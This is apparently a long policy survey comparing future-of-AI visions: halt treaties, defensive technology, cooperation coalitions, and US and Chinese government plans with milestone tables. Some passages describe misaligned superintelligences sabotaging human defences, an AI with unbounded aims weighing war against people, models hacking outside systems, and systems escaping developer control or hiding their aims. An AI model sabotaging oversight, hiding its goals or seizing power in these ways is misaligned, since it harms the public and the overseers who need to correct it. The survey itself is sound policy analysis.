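Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that good preparation could foil any particular attack. But in his scenario, the first superintelligences are all misaligned, and they merge with their rivals or drive them out of business before anyone needs the defences. Nobody else could then build good enough defences, and the misaligned systems would sabotage any that threatened their plans. Adding companies might not help because, as a commenter points out, they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

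Davidson replies that employees could ask human experts to list the best defences and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI missed a very good idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo expects a few employees to become suspicious but doubts they could convince enough colleagues. They also disagree about how far behind the defenders can be. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine because large physical projects take years, whereas Kokotajlo fears it would be fatal.

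Even with aligned AI, defence could come too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect a period when AI can attack critical systems that nobody has yet secured. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky similarly asks why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built one that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

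Buterin argues that the risk of partial failure would deter an AI from a biological attack if it already had a powerful position to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win a biological war against AI. His hope for deterrence is reasonable, and the same defences would protect people from terrorists and weaker AI systems. Against the strongest AI, though, the defences depend on at least one trustworthy developer staying close behind it.

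Buterin accepts that his case is stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. He would slow it down, preferably with a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he regards a race to beat China as more dangerous than many Americans do. He also wants AI capabilities to spread and warns against treating open models as simply bad, whereas Aguirre would restrict them. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which would provide safety without taking away people's freedom.

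### Between domination and erosion

Nora Ammann, a researcher who wrote her account with Claude, worries about two kinds of failure. In the first, a person, company or AI system gets far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone else. Spreading power prevents this but may cause the second, in which nobody dominates and competition gradually forces everyone to give up whatever doesn't help them compete, including human control.

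Ammann hopes to avoid both through coalitions of people and AI systems that gain more from cooperation than from conflict. Many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because it takes too much effort to establish the facts, work out what each party wants, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps to them. AI could make all of this easier, for example by giving each person an advocate that understands their interests and can negotiate thousands of agreements at once.

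Her first stage is to build tools for cooperation, such as reliable shared information, AI advocates and tamper-evident sensors. Coalitions then use them to reach agreements that were previously too difficult. They spend part of the gains on protections that markets provide too little of, including secure software and screening of DNA orders, and the rest on health, art, exploration and other things that make life good. Stronger defences discourage attacks and greater prosperity attracts new members, so each round of investment makes the next one easier.

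The path assumes that, for at least a handful of years, AI will improve quickly but without one enormous jump, and no single actor will dominate. Ammann also believes that present methods can produce essentially aligned AI systems, whereas in Kokotajlo's scenario they cannot. She accepts that her story may be of little use if AI takes off very fast and soon. Amodei's report that recursive self-improvement was beginning in September 2026 makes this more worrying, although faster progress doesn't necessarily give one company a decisive lead.

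### Why abundance might make cooperation pay

Ammann draws on Drexler's Paretotopia to explain why powerful actors would join. The name refers to Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. Once AI can make everybody vastly richer, powerful actors would gain little more by taking someone else's share.

In a simple model, two states each have one unit of wealth, and AI can multiply the total by *G*. If they cooperate, each ends up with *G*. If they fight, the winner gets 2*G* − 1 and the loser keeps its single unit. If each doubling of wealth is worth as much to a state as the previous one, fighting is the better choice only when the chance of winning is above ln *G* / ln(2*G* − 1). This threshold is 63% when wealth doubles, 78% when it grows tenfold and 91% when it grows a thousandfold.

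The argument fails for actors with unbounded aims, such as an AI that values the billionth unit of something as much as the first. Such an AI would fight whenever its chance of winning was above 50%, however large *G* became. So would a ruler who wanted status and cared only about having a larger share than the rival.

The prospect of a destructive war deters the AI with unbounded aims but not the ruler. If fighting destroys half of the enlarged total, the winner gets *G* − 1, which is less than it would have had in peace, so the AI should cooperate. The ruler should still fight if the odds of winning are above 50%, because victory would bring nearly all of what remained. Good defences can make conquest wasteful or unlikely to succeed, but abundance alone won't satisfy someone who wants to be above everyone else.

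Cooperation can also leave people behind. In Ammann's example, Alice has two units of resources, Bob has one, and both amounts double every year, so Bob is always one year behind Alice. If he started with a thousandth of her resources, he would be about ten years behind. If he started with nothing, he would always have nothing. Someone whose only asset was a job that AI has taken would be in that position. Such people would need a share of the assets before they could benefit from better bargaining.

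### Stopping before superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the only acceptable course is to stop until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Their proposed treaty sets detailed rules for roughly what Plan S in AI 2040 outlines. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Existing models could stay in use. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that used about four times the permitted compute.

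Owners would have to put any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at full speed could reach the level that requires monitoring in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the banned level.

That protection wouldn't last if research continued. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, the hidden cluster could reach the same capability in under three months. They therefore propose banning research that makes general AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could look for violations through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

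It would still be difficult to confirm that nobody was doing the research, which Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes as one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors have better ways to check the chips. Chips that train a large model together need to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that only run models need to exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips, which would hamper training but allow ordinary use. Better methods of training across distant data centres could defeat these limits.

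Scher also cites earlier agreements on nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying gases to show that governments have done similar things. He notes that the market for the gases was around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion. The size of a market and the value of a company aren't directly comparable, but the AI industry has much more to lose.

The treaty has to take effect before AI can automate much of AI research. After that, existing models could find better algorithms without a large training run, and inspectors would also have to control how people use models. If negotiations and the first inspections take a year, governments would have to begin by the end of 2027, based on Kokotajlo's estimate for full automation. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist, so they suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency.

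### What follows a halt

Among people who want to stop AI, Byrnes distinguishes those who don't want transformative AI yet from those who never want it. Scher and colleagues belong to the first group. They might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious project under global monitoring was ready to build it. Until then, people would have existing models and safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Daily life would be much as it is in Aguirre's future, but with less capable general tools.

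The halt might have to last for decades, and treaties tend to decay. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, a treaty has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its annual risk of collapse has to be no more than about 3.4%. Because the proposal leaves the chips in place, a country that withdrew could resume training quickly.

Scher and colleagues propose responding to violations with sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action to disrupt a project. They also think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, even if it turned out not to be enough. This is a good reply to the worry about decay, because a treaty that eventually fails can still have been useful. But researchers must be able to make progress on alignment during the pause, and the rules have to allow alignment work that might also make AI more capable.

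Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. In November, the magazine Reason reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argued that it would also criminalise some of today's AI, so how the bill defines those traits matters a great deal.

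The bill had not become law by early December. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Casar says a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so either ban would need a treaty soon afterwards.

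| Path | Milestone | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Developers face strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Before detailed regulation is ready | Stated |
| Tool AI | The United States and China enforce caps on compute | No date | Stated |
| Tool AI | Governments restrict the most capable agents already on sale | Before armies and businesses depend on them | Inferred |
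| Tool AI | A measure of how much autonomy is too much | Before the liability rules take effect | Missing |
| Defensive technology | Critical systems run on verified software and hardware | Before attackers have equally good bug-finding AI | Inferred |
| Defensive technology | Detectors recognise new pathogens, and cleaner air covers most places where diseases spread | Before AI makes engineered pandemics easy | Inferred |
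| Defensive technology | Key decision-makers have AI that protects them from manipulation | Before they give the leading AI more power | Stated; timing inferred |
| Defensive technology | A trustworthy developer stays close behind the leading AI | Throughout the transition period | Inferred |
| Gradual change | People and AI systems can make and check agreements cheaply | Within the next several years | Stated |
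| Gradual change | No actor gains a decisive advantage | Throughout the transition period | Stated |
| Gradual change | A way to give people without assets a share of the gains | Before AI replaces most paid work | Missing |
| Halt | A treaty stops large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Before AI can automate AI research | Stated |
| Halt | The United States and China begin negotiations | End of 2027, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 | Inferred |
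| Halt | The United States enacts a ban and other countries join it | Within about six months of an American pause | Inferred |
| Halt | Researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems | Before governments lift the restrictions | Stated |
| Halt | A reliable way to detect banned research | Before the treaty takes effect | Missing |

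## Government visions: the United States and China

Tool AI, Plan A and a halt all depend on binding rules in the United States and China. In July 2025 the two governments published plans three days apart. The American government describes AI development as a race it has to win. The Chinese government sets targets for how widely people use AI and has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither government has said what should happen if somebody builds superintelligence.

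### What winning would consist of

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it, as it won the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, from chips to models to applications, will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It promises Americans a "new golden age" of new drugs, materials and sources of energy, in which AI complements people's work rather than replacing it.

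The plan gives no date for this and no figure for how far ahead the country has to be. It contains at least four conditions that would have to hold. The measures in the table are inferred.

| Condition in the plan | What an observer could count |
|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems are American | Scores of the best American and foreign models on the same tests |
| Americans lead in using AI | The share of firms and agencies that use it, and their gains in productivity |
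| Allies build on American technology | Countries whose companies and public services run on American chips and models |
| Adversaries lack advanced compute | Advanced chips that reach them despite export controls |

A country can meet some of these conditions and miss others. The United States could have the strongest model while most countries used a free Chinese one that was good enough. The conditions can also conflict. The White House wants to export complete packages of American hardware and software to every country willing to join its "AI alliance", and warns that countries it fails to supply will turn to its rivals. But any chip sold abroad could be diverted to China, so the plan also recommends location checks on chips and closer monitoring of countries where diversion is likely.

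The space race is a less helpful comparison than it looks, because it had a finish line. Americans reached the Moon in July 1969, and six years later an American and a Soviet crew docked in orbit. A lead in AI can disappear when a competitor releases its next model. President Trump's foreword asks the country to "achieve and maintain" dominance, and maintaining it has no end point.

The plan also doesn't say what would follow a win. It comes closest when it describes an "enduring global alliance" built on American technology, with adversaries outside it. Under Amodei's entente, by contrast, even the democracies' worst adversaries would eventually rather join than compete. The White House offers China no such terms, and doesn't say how large a lead would allow the United States to relax its export controls or spend time on safety. This matters for every vision that includes a slowdown, because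 the argument that the United States can't slow down until it has won will always apply if nobody has defined winning.

Most of the plan's own milestones are things a government department can do by itself. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed all 103 recommendations and found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven and partly carried out 54. Nine more were in progress, and outsiders couldn't verify the other 33. Progress was greatest where an agency could finish the job by publishing a document. By contrast, the export programme had received 78 applications but had not named a priority package. For the second year, the Wilson Center proposes harder measures, such as whether grants reach workers, utilities deliver power and exports turn into financed agreements. Those would be proper milestones, because outsiders could observe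 them and an agency couldn't meet them just by publishing something, but meeting them all still wouldn't show whether America had won.

### Early access to the strongest models

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is narrower and more exact. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

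The government gets the model up to 30 days before the trusted partners do, and the public may have to wait longer. The government helps choose the partners, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. If the partners also had the model for 30 days before its public release, the government would have it for up to 60 days before the public did. But the government's period could be as short as one day, and companies can choose not to take part. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

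The queue is a sensible response to Buterin's problem of old software, which attackers can search for flaws as soon as they have a good enough AI. The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, through which companies and infrastructure operators would find flaws and distribute fixes. It calls for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. A month's head start helps a hospital only if its staff can install the fixes within that month, so the main measure of progress should be the speed of repair, for which the order sets no target.

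Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the definition even if it could help someone design a pathogen or was good at hiding its aims from its developers. As with Hassabis's proposed standards body, the access period counts back from a planned release, so it misses models that a company uses only internally.

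The public can't judge how well the framework deals with any of this. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Secrecy is reasonable for the hacking tests, because publishing them would help attackers. It is harder to justify for the rules on who gets early access, because a bank or software company that gets access a month early has an advantage over its competitors.

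### Voluntary terms and an export control

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Wilson Center describes a temporary control that limited non-Americans' access to a model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. An October analysis in Lawfare says the action forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It calls the overall result a licensing system in practice.

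The two actions are legally compatible. The order only says that this section creates no licensing power, and it leaves older powers, such as those over exports, unchanged. Every developer has now seen what the government can do, though. Giving officials early access to a new model is still voluntary, but refusing has become riskier because they may be more likely to restrict a model they haven't examined.

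Several visions need a state that can act within days to stop a dangerous model, and the United States has shown that it can act that quickly. But developers can't prepare for a rule without knowing what triggers it. If officials had announced beforehand which kinds of safeguard failure would lead to an export control, and what repairs would end it, Anthropic's competitors could have tested for the same faults. Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger of a system escaping its developer's control. They are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, but such a system is dangerous whatever the nationality of its users.

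### The Accord and its deadlines

The administration then turned from single models to companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (part of SpaceX). Microsoft isn't among the six, so the Accord doesn't cover Suleyman's humanist superintelligence.

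The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as deployment, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

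The Accord covers training, so it applies even to models that a company never releases. The fourth layer also addresses a real failure. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). More testing wouldn't have helped much, since the executives had already been warned. A board committee might have helped if the people who gave the warnings could reach it without going through those executives.

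Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The Accord says that laws may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties. Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated the matter as more or less settled, while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

The original Accord had no dates, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some in December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

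| Deadline | What each company has committed itself to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene the board committee that reviews compliance |

These are the nearest dated milestones in any of the seven cases, and people outside the companies can check some of them, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. As Stan points out, there is also no deadline for auditors to finish their work. Each company could therefore meet all five commitments by the end of January before any outsider has confirmed that even one control works.

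A more useful milestone would be a date by which each auditor must deliver its first findings, with a public summary. If AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo estimated, and companies need a year to correct what the auditors find, the findings are needed by the end of 2027, 11 months after the standards take effect. The task force could ask for this, since in October it told AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehave (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Karpf's objection to Anthropic's evaluators applies here too, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

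### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

The "super intelligence" in the Accord's name means AI in general, not systems far beyond human ability. It is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*), but the president's science adviser had until 28 November to send him a draft law defining the new term (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026).

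This matters to anyone who wants a limit. When Altman, Scher or Senator Sanders writes about restricting superintelligence, they mean something that doesn't exist yet, but the government uses the word for programs as simple as a spam filter. A negotiator who promised to "limit super intelligence" could be promising almost anything, and an opponent could describe a narrow ban as a ban on all AI. The draft law could solve this by defining a separate category for superintelligence in the usual sense.

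Trump himself seems to notice some difference. In December he said of the technology that "it might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Neither his remark nor the American texts described here set a threshold.

### China's targets for using AI

China's main plan for AI, unlike the American one, sets numerical targets. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025 as its opinions on the AI Plus initiative. The State Council aims to integrate AI broadly and deeply with six fields by 2027: science and technology, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, governance and international cooperation. It also aims for the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by then and 90% by 2030.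 It gives no percentage for 2035, by which time China is to have fully entered a new stage of an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society", in support of its wider goal of basically achieving socialist modernisation.

The second figure refers to *yingyong pujilü*, which means roughly how widespread an application has become. English-language summaries often misreport it as AI running 90% of the Chinese economy. The State Council doesn't say whether it is counting people, companies or devices. Intelligent terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, household equipment and wearable devices, so both an agent that runs a factory and a phone that tidies up photographs could count.

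How hard the target is depends on what officials count. If they count people, 70% of China's population of about 1.41 billion is about 985 million users. The China Internet Network Information Center, which conducts the official surveys of internet use, put the number of people using generative AI at 515 million in June 2025. China would have to add about 16 million users a month to reach the target by the end of 2027. The 2030 target would be harder still because it would require 1.27 billion users. Only about 1.12 billion people were online in June 2025, so nearly 150 million more would first need an internet connection.

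Suppose officials count phones, every phone sold since the start of 2025 qualifies, and people replace their phones evenly over four years. Then 75% of phones in use will qualify by the end of 2027, and China would meet the first target without anyone changing what they do. A count of companies has a similar weakness, because a shop that asks a chatbot for a slogan once a month would count as much as a carmaker whose AI agents manage its supplies.

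Unless the Chinese government publishes its definition well before the end of 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether it succeeded. Even a clear adoption rate would measure how widely AI is used, not whether people are better off. The State Council does ask officials to assess the risk to jobs and to steer innovation towards uses that create employment, which is close to the American hope that AI will complement workers. In these documents, neither government has a plan for paying people if AI replaces most workers.

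China could reach both percentages with today's models. Doing so depends on price, training, electricity and convenience, not on AI that exceeds human ability. AI Plus would therefore remain workable under a ceiling on capability, such as the one in Plan A, or even under a halt that left existing models in use, although growth and science would gain less.

### The five-year plan and the race for chips

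China wants to spread AI, but it also seeks leadership. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI already aimed to make China the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", which would be a weaker aim because the world can have several major centres.

China's current five-year plan runs from 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted the recommendations for it in October 2025, and the national legislature approved the full plan in March 2026. The recommendations call for carrying out AI Plus across the board and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. They also call for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in core technologies, with chips listed first.

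This goal conflicts with the American plan much more directly than the adoption targets do. The White House wants new controls on chipmaking machines and their parts, and wants allies to adopt them too so that China can't buy elsewhere. A Chinese breakthrough would make these controls mostly ineffective, but if they work, China won't achieve it.

China's timetable sets a deadline for the United States. American governments can offer to relax the chip controls in exchange for concessions, such as inspections or a limit on the speed of development, only while China still needs the chips. If Chinese companies can make enough good chips by the end of 2030, the offer will be worth little after that. If an agreement takes a year to negotiate and two years to put into effect, talks would have to start by the end of 2027 for the United States to have this leverage throughout. China could miss its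 target, as it has missed earlier targets for chips, but relying on that would be risky for American negotiators. The deal imagined in Plan A, signed around 2029, would come late on this schedule.

### A world organisation in Shanghai

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points include sharing infrastructure and data, helping poorer countries build their own AI capabilities, writing common standards, and using the United Nations as the main channel for governance. The point on safety proposes risk assessments, rules that vary with the level of risk, a system for testing models, and shared information about threats and emergencies.

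Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He also mentioned chip shortages and limits on the exchange of talent, apparently referring to the United States without naming it.

The offer will appeal to governments that can't build their own frontier models. They have little say in the American plan, where countries join an alliance by buying American AI. But the 13 points don't give the cooperation organisation the right to inspect data centres, including Chinese ones, or a way to respond when a member breaks the rules. It would need both to regulate AI as Plan A or Scher and colleagues propose.

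The organisation would also need the United States as a member. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the American delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Under the Action Plan, American diplomats are to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, so the United States is very unlikely to join one based in Shanghai. Without the United States, the organisation might still spread AI to more countries, but it couldn't set a limit that covers the strongest models.

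### What both countries can have

Both governments could meet their aims for AI adoption. A Chinese hospital that starts using AI doesn't stop an American hospital from doing the same, and each country may benefit from discoveries made in the other. The two countries compete for some inputs, mainly chips, but factories can increase production to supply what ordinary use requires.

The American and Chinese goals for AI exports are partly compatible. The White House wants American technology to be the "gold standard" worldwide, while China offers AI as a public good for developing countries. Many countries could use both. If 70% of countries used American AI and 70% used Chinese AI, at least 40% would use both, and both governments could claim success. But they can't both succeed if each asks its partners to exclude the other's technology. The American plan leans toward exclusion, since it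 calls for allies to follow American export controls and for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure behind American AI.

Exclusive leadership is the part of these visions that the two countries can't both achieve, because only one can own the most powerful system. They might divide the field, with the United States ahead in frontier models and China ahead in robots and factories, but the White House also wants to lead in applications and manufacturing, where China's planners want to lead too. No amount of growth makes the goal easier to reach, because each country succeeds only if the other fails. The ruler in the discussion of Paretotopia, who cares only about having more than a rival, has the same problem.

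A verified freeze would preserve the countries' ranking at the time it began. The United States could then keep the most powerful systems indefinitely without building stronger ones, so a freeze would be one way to win in this narrow sense. As with Amodei's global pacing, China would need a reason to accept second place.

### What the texts contain about losing control

Both governments recognise that people may fail to control AI, but they treat this risk as a problem to manage while pursuing other goals.

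| Text | Superintelligence | Loss of control | The other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's AI Action Plan | Not discussed | Admits that experts poorly understand how frontier models work; funds research on interpretability and control | A rival to deny chips to and counter in international bodies |
| The June 2026 order | Not discussed | Covers hacking ability only | Refers to adversaries in general |
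| The Accord | The word means AI in general | Companies monitor alignment and stop models from hacking | Deals with American companies only |
| AI Plus | No target | Mentions opaque models, false answers and discrimination | Calls for international cooperation |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | No separate rules | Asks for testing, traceability and shared emergency responses | Doesn't name the United States |

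The American plan calls for research on control largely so that the armed forces can rely on AI where lives are at stake. This motive is narrower than Amodei's or Kokotajlo's, but the research could be the same, because a system that generals can predict is also easier to supervise. The plan also directs the government to test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and argues that what American models can do today shows what foreign adversaries will have soon.

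China's clearest statement on control is in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a more technical document published in September 2025 under the direction of the internet regulator. The framework includes preventing loss of control among its principles. It guides developers and officials but sets no limit on how capable a model may become. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Plan A's final step, in which an AI takes charge of the missiles, would require both countries to abandon that position.

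International declarations commit states to very little beyond this. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which calls for secure and trustworthy AI and relies on voluntary cooperation. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue gives governments a place to compare experience, so neither requires a state to change its laws or open a data centre to inspection. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which came out of a meeting in North Carolina in September, presents AI mainly as a source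 of productivity and industrial growth. These forums could help governments agree on the facts and definitions a treaty would need, but none of these texts limits how fast a government can build superintelligence.

| Country | Milestone | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The most powerful AI is American, and allies build on American technology | No date | Stated |
| United States | The government can examine models with advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them | Stated; voluntary |
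| United States | Six companies have safety teams, outside auditors and a timetable for controls | 31 December 2026 | Stated; voluntary |
| United States | Minimum internal standards are in place, and board committees aim to meet | 31 January 2027 | Stated; voluntary |
| United States | Auditors report their first findings | End of 2027, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 | Inferred |
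| United States | Talks begin on any bargain that uses chip controls as leverage | End of 2027, if China meets its goal for chips by the end of 2030 | Inferred |
| United States | A definition of winning, and a plan for what follows | Before the race becomes a permanent reason not to slow down | Missing |
| China | Adoption of intelligent terminals, agents and other applications exceeds 70% | 2027 | Stated |
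| China | Adoption exceeds 90% | 2030 | Stated |
| China | Decisive breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies | 2026–2030 | Stated |
| China | An intelligent economy and society | 2035 | Stated |
| China | A published definition of the adoption rate | Before the end of 2027 | Missing |
| China | Inspection rights in the world organisation it proposes | Before the organisation could enforce any limit | Missing |
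| Both | A rule on whether, when and by whom superintelligence may be built | Before either country's companies fully automate AI research | Missing |

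## Which milestones the visions share and where they conflict

The American and Chinese plans contain no rule on who may build superintelligence, but most of the other visions need one that both governments accept. This comparison covers 13 visions, counting each member of a grouped case separately.

### The visions side by side

In the matrix, S marks a milestone that the vision's authors state, and I marks an inferred one, which they don't state but the good outcome requires. R marks one that they reject, and a dash marks an absent one, which they neither state nor need.

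"Safety first" means developers show a system is safe before they move on to a stronger one. "Cooperation tools" are AI that helps people reason and bargain, or equipment for checking agreements. "Income" is a livelihood for people whose work AI has replaced.

| Vision | Cures or abundance | Safety first | Wide access | Cooperation tools | Limit on both the US and China | General superintelligence | Lead for the US or its allies | Income |
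|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| OpenAI | S | S | S | I | I | S | – | S |
| Google DeepMind | S | S | I | I | I | I | – | S |
| Microsoft | S | I | S | I | I | R | – | – |
| Meta | S | I | S | I | – | S | – | R |
| Plan A | S | S | S | S | S | S | R | S |
| Viatopia | S | S | I | S | I | I | I | I |
| Tool AI | S | S | I | S | S | R, for now | – | S |
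| Defensive technology | S | I | S | S | I | – | – | – |
| Gradual change | S | I | S | S | – | – | – | I |
| Halt | – | S | S | S | S | R, for now | – | – |
| United States | S | – | S | – | – | – | S | – |
| China | S | – | S | – | – | – | R | – |

Nine of the 11 visions from outside government state or need a limit on both countries. Neither government's plan includes one, although only governments could put one in place. Anthropic's is the only vision that states all eight milestones, including both a lead over China and a limit that China accepts.

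### What they have in common

Twelve of the 13 visions promise cures, growth or abundance, and the other, the halt, mainly postpones them. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus and argues that it avoids the hard questions. A world in which AI cures cancer but changes little else probably wouldn't last, because somebody would push the technology further. Even with abundance, not everyone can have the highest rank. The consensus is still useful to a negotiator, who can offer faster drug trials to supporters of almost any vision without asking them to give anything up.

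Every vision from outside government also requires some evidence of safety before developers build much stronger systems. In July 2026 Axios reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each argued in writing, over a five-week period, for regulating frontier AI as soon as possible. The visions differ much more on what counts as evidence. Hassabis would give reviewers up to 30 days with a model before its release, whereas Scher and colleagues want researchers to spend years solving alignment problems first.

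Wide access appears in every row, but it means different things. Altman wants a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, while people living under a halt would keep the models they already have. The White House wants to supply its allies, and the State Council measures how widely people use smart devices and agents. All of these except Altman's could happen next year.

The survey's best practical suggestion is to speed up tools for reasoning, forecasting, negotiating and coordinating, because they help under nearly every vision. Communities with different values need these tools in order to coexist, and people who want to postpone permanent choices need them in order to learn more first. In the matrix, four of the five companies need such tools but don't make them a milestone. The tools also carry a risk, because it is hard to tell an AI that represents a person's preferences from one that gradually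 shapes them.

### When two visions really conflict

Two visions conflict only if no course of events could include the milestones of both. Many apparent conflicts don't meet this definition. For example, Altman expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, while Plan A puts superintelligence at 2040. But Altman's date is only a forecast, and he could still get the future he wants if superintelligence arrived in 2040.

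Cures and a slowdown are also compatible, but only barely. If laboratory work, approval and supply each take a year, in sequence, then meeting Amodei's date for cures, the end of 2036, requires the underlying discoveries by the end of 2033. By then, Plan A's governments would have resumed AI training and would be raising the limit on AI capability. If approval takes seven and a half years, about as long as it does now, the discoveries would have to come by mid-2027, before Plan A begins.

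Rival plans for the universe may be compatible. The survey describes a "stratified utopia" in which people who care about families and sacred places keep Earth and the rest of the solar system, while those who want to create as much value as possible take the distant galaxies. Each group could get about 99% of what it wants.

Comparing the 13 visions two at a time can miss conflicts, however, because three milestones can be impossible together even when any two of them are possible. For example, the White House wants the United States to keep its lead, Amodei wants up to two extra years for safety, and China's planners want to advance as fast as they can. Suppose that the United States is 12 months ahead. If it delays for two years, it can stay ahead only if China also slows down. If China advances at full speed, the United States can either stay ahead by not delaying or delay for two years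 and end up a year behind.

### Whether and when superintelligence exists

Suleyman's permanent limit is the hardest to reconcile with the other visions. If he only means that Microsoft won't build a general superintelligence, OpenAI can build one and both companies get what they want. But his reason for the limit is that nobody knows how to control such a system, which would be just as true of OpenAI's. If the limit applies to every developer, his vision conflicts with all six that include superintelligence.

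The halt and Plan A look much closer, since both put off superintelligence until researchers can align it. They conflict over the 2030s, when Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs, while Plan A would have both countries train models up to the level of the best human experts and then use them to solve alignment. The two paths could still reach a similar outcome decades later if the halt ended with a monitored international project.

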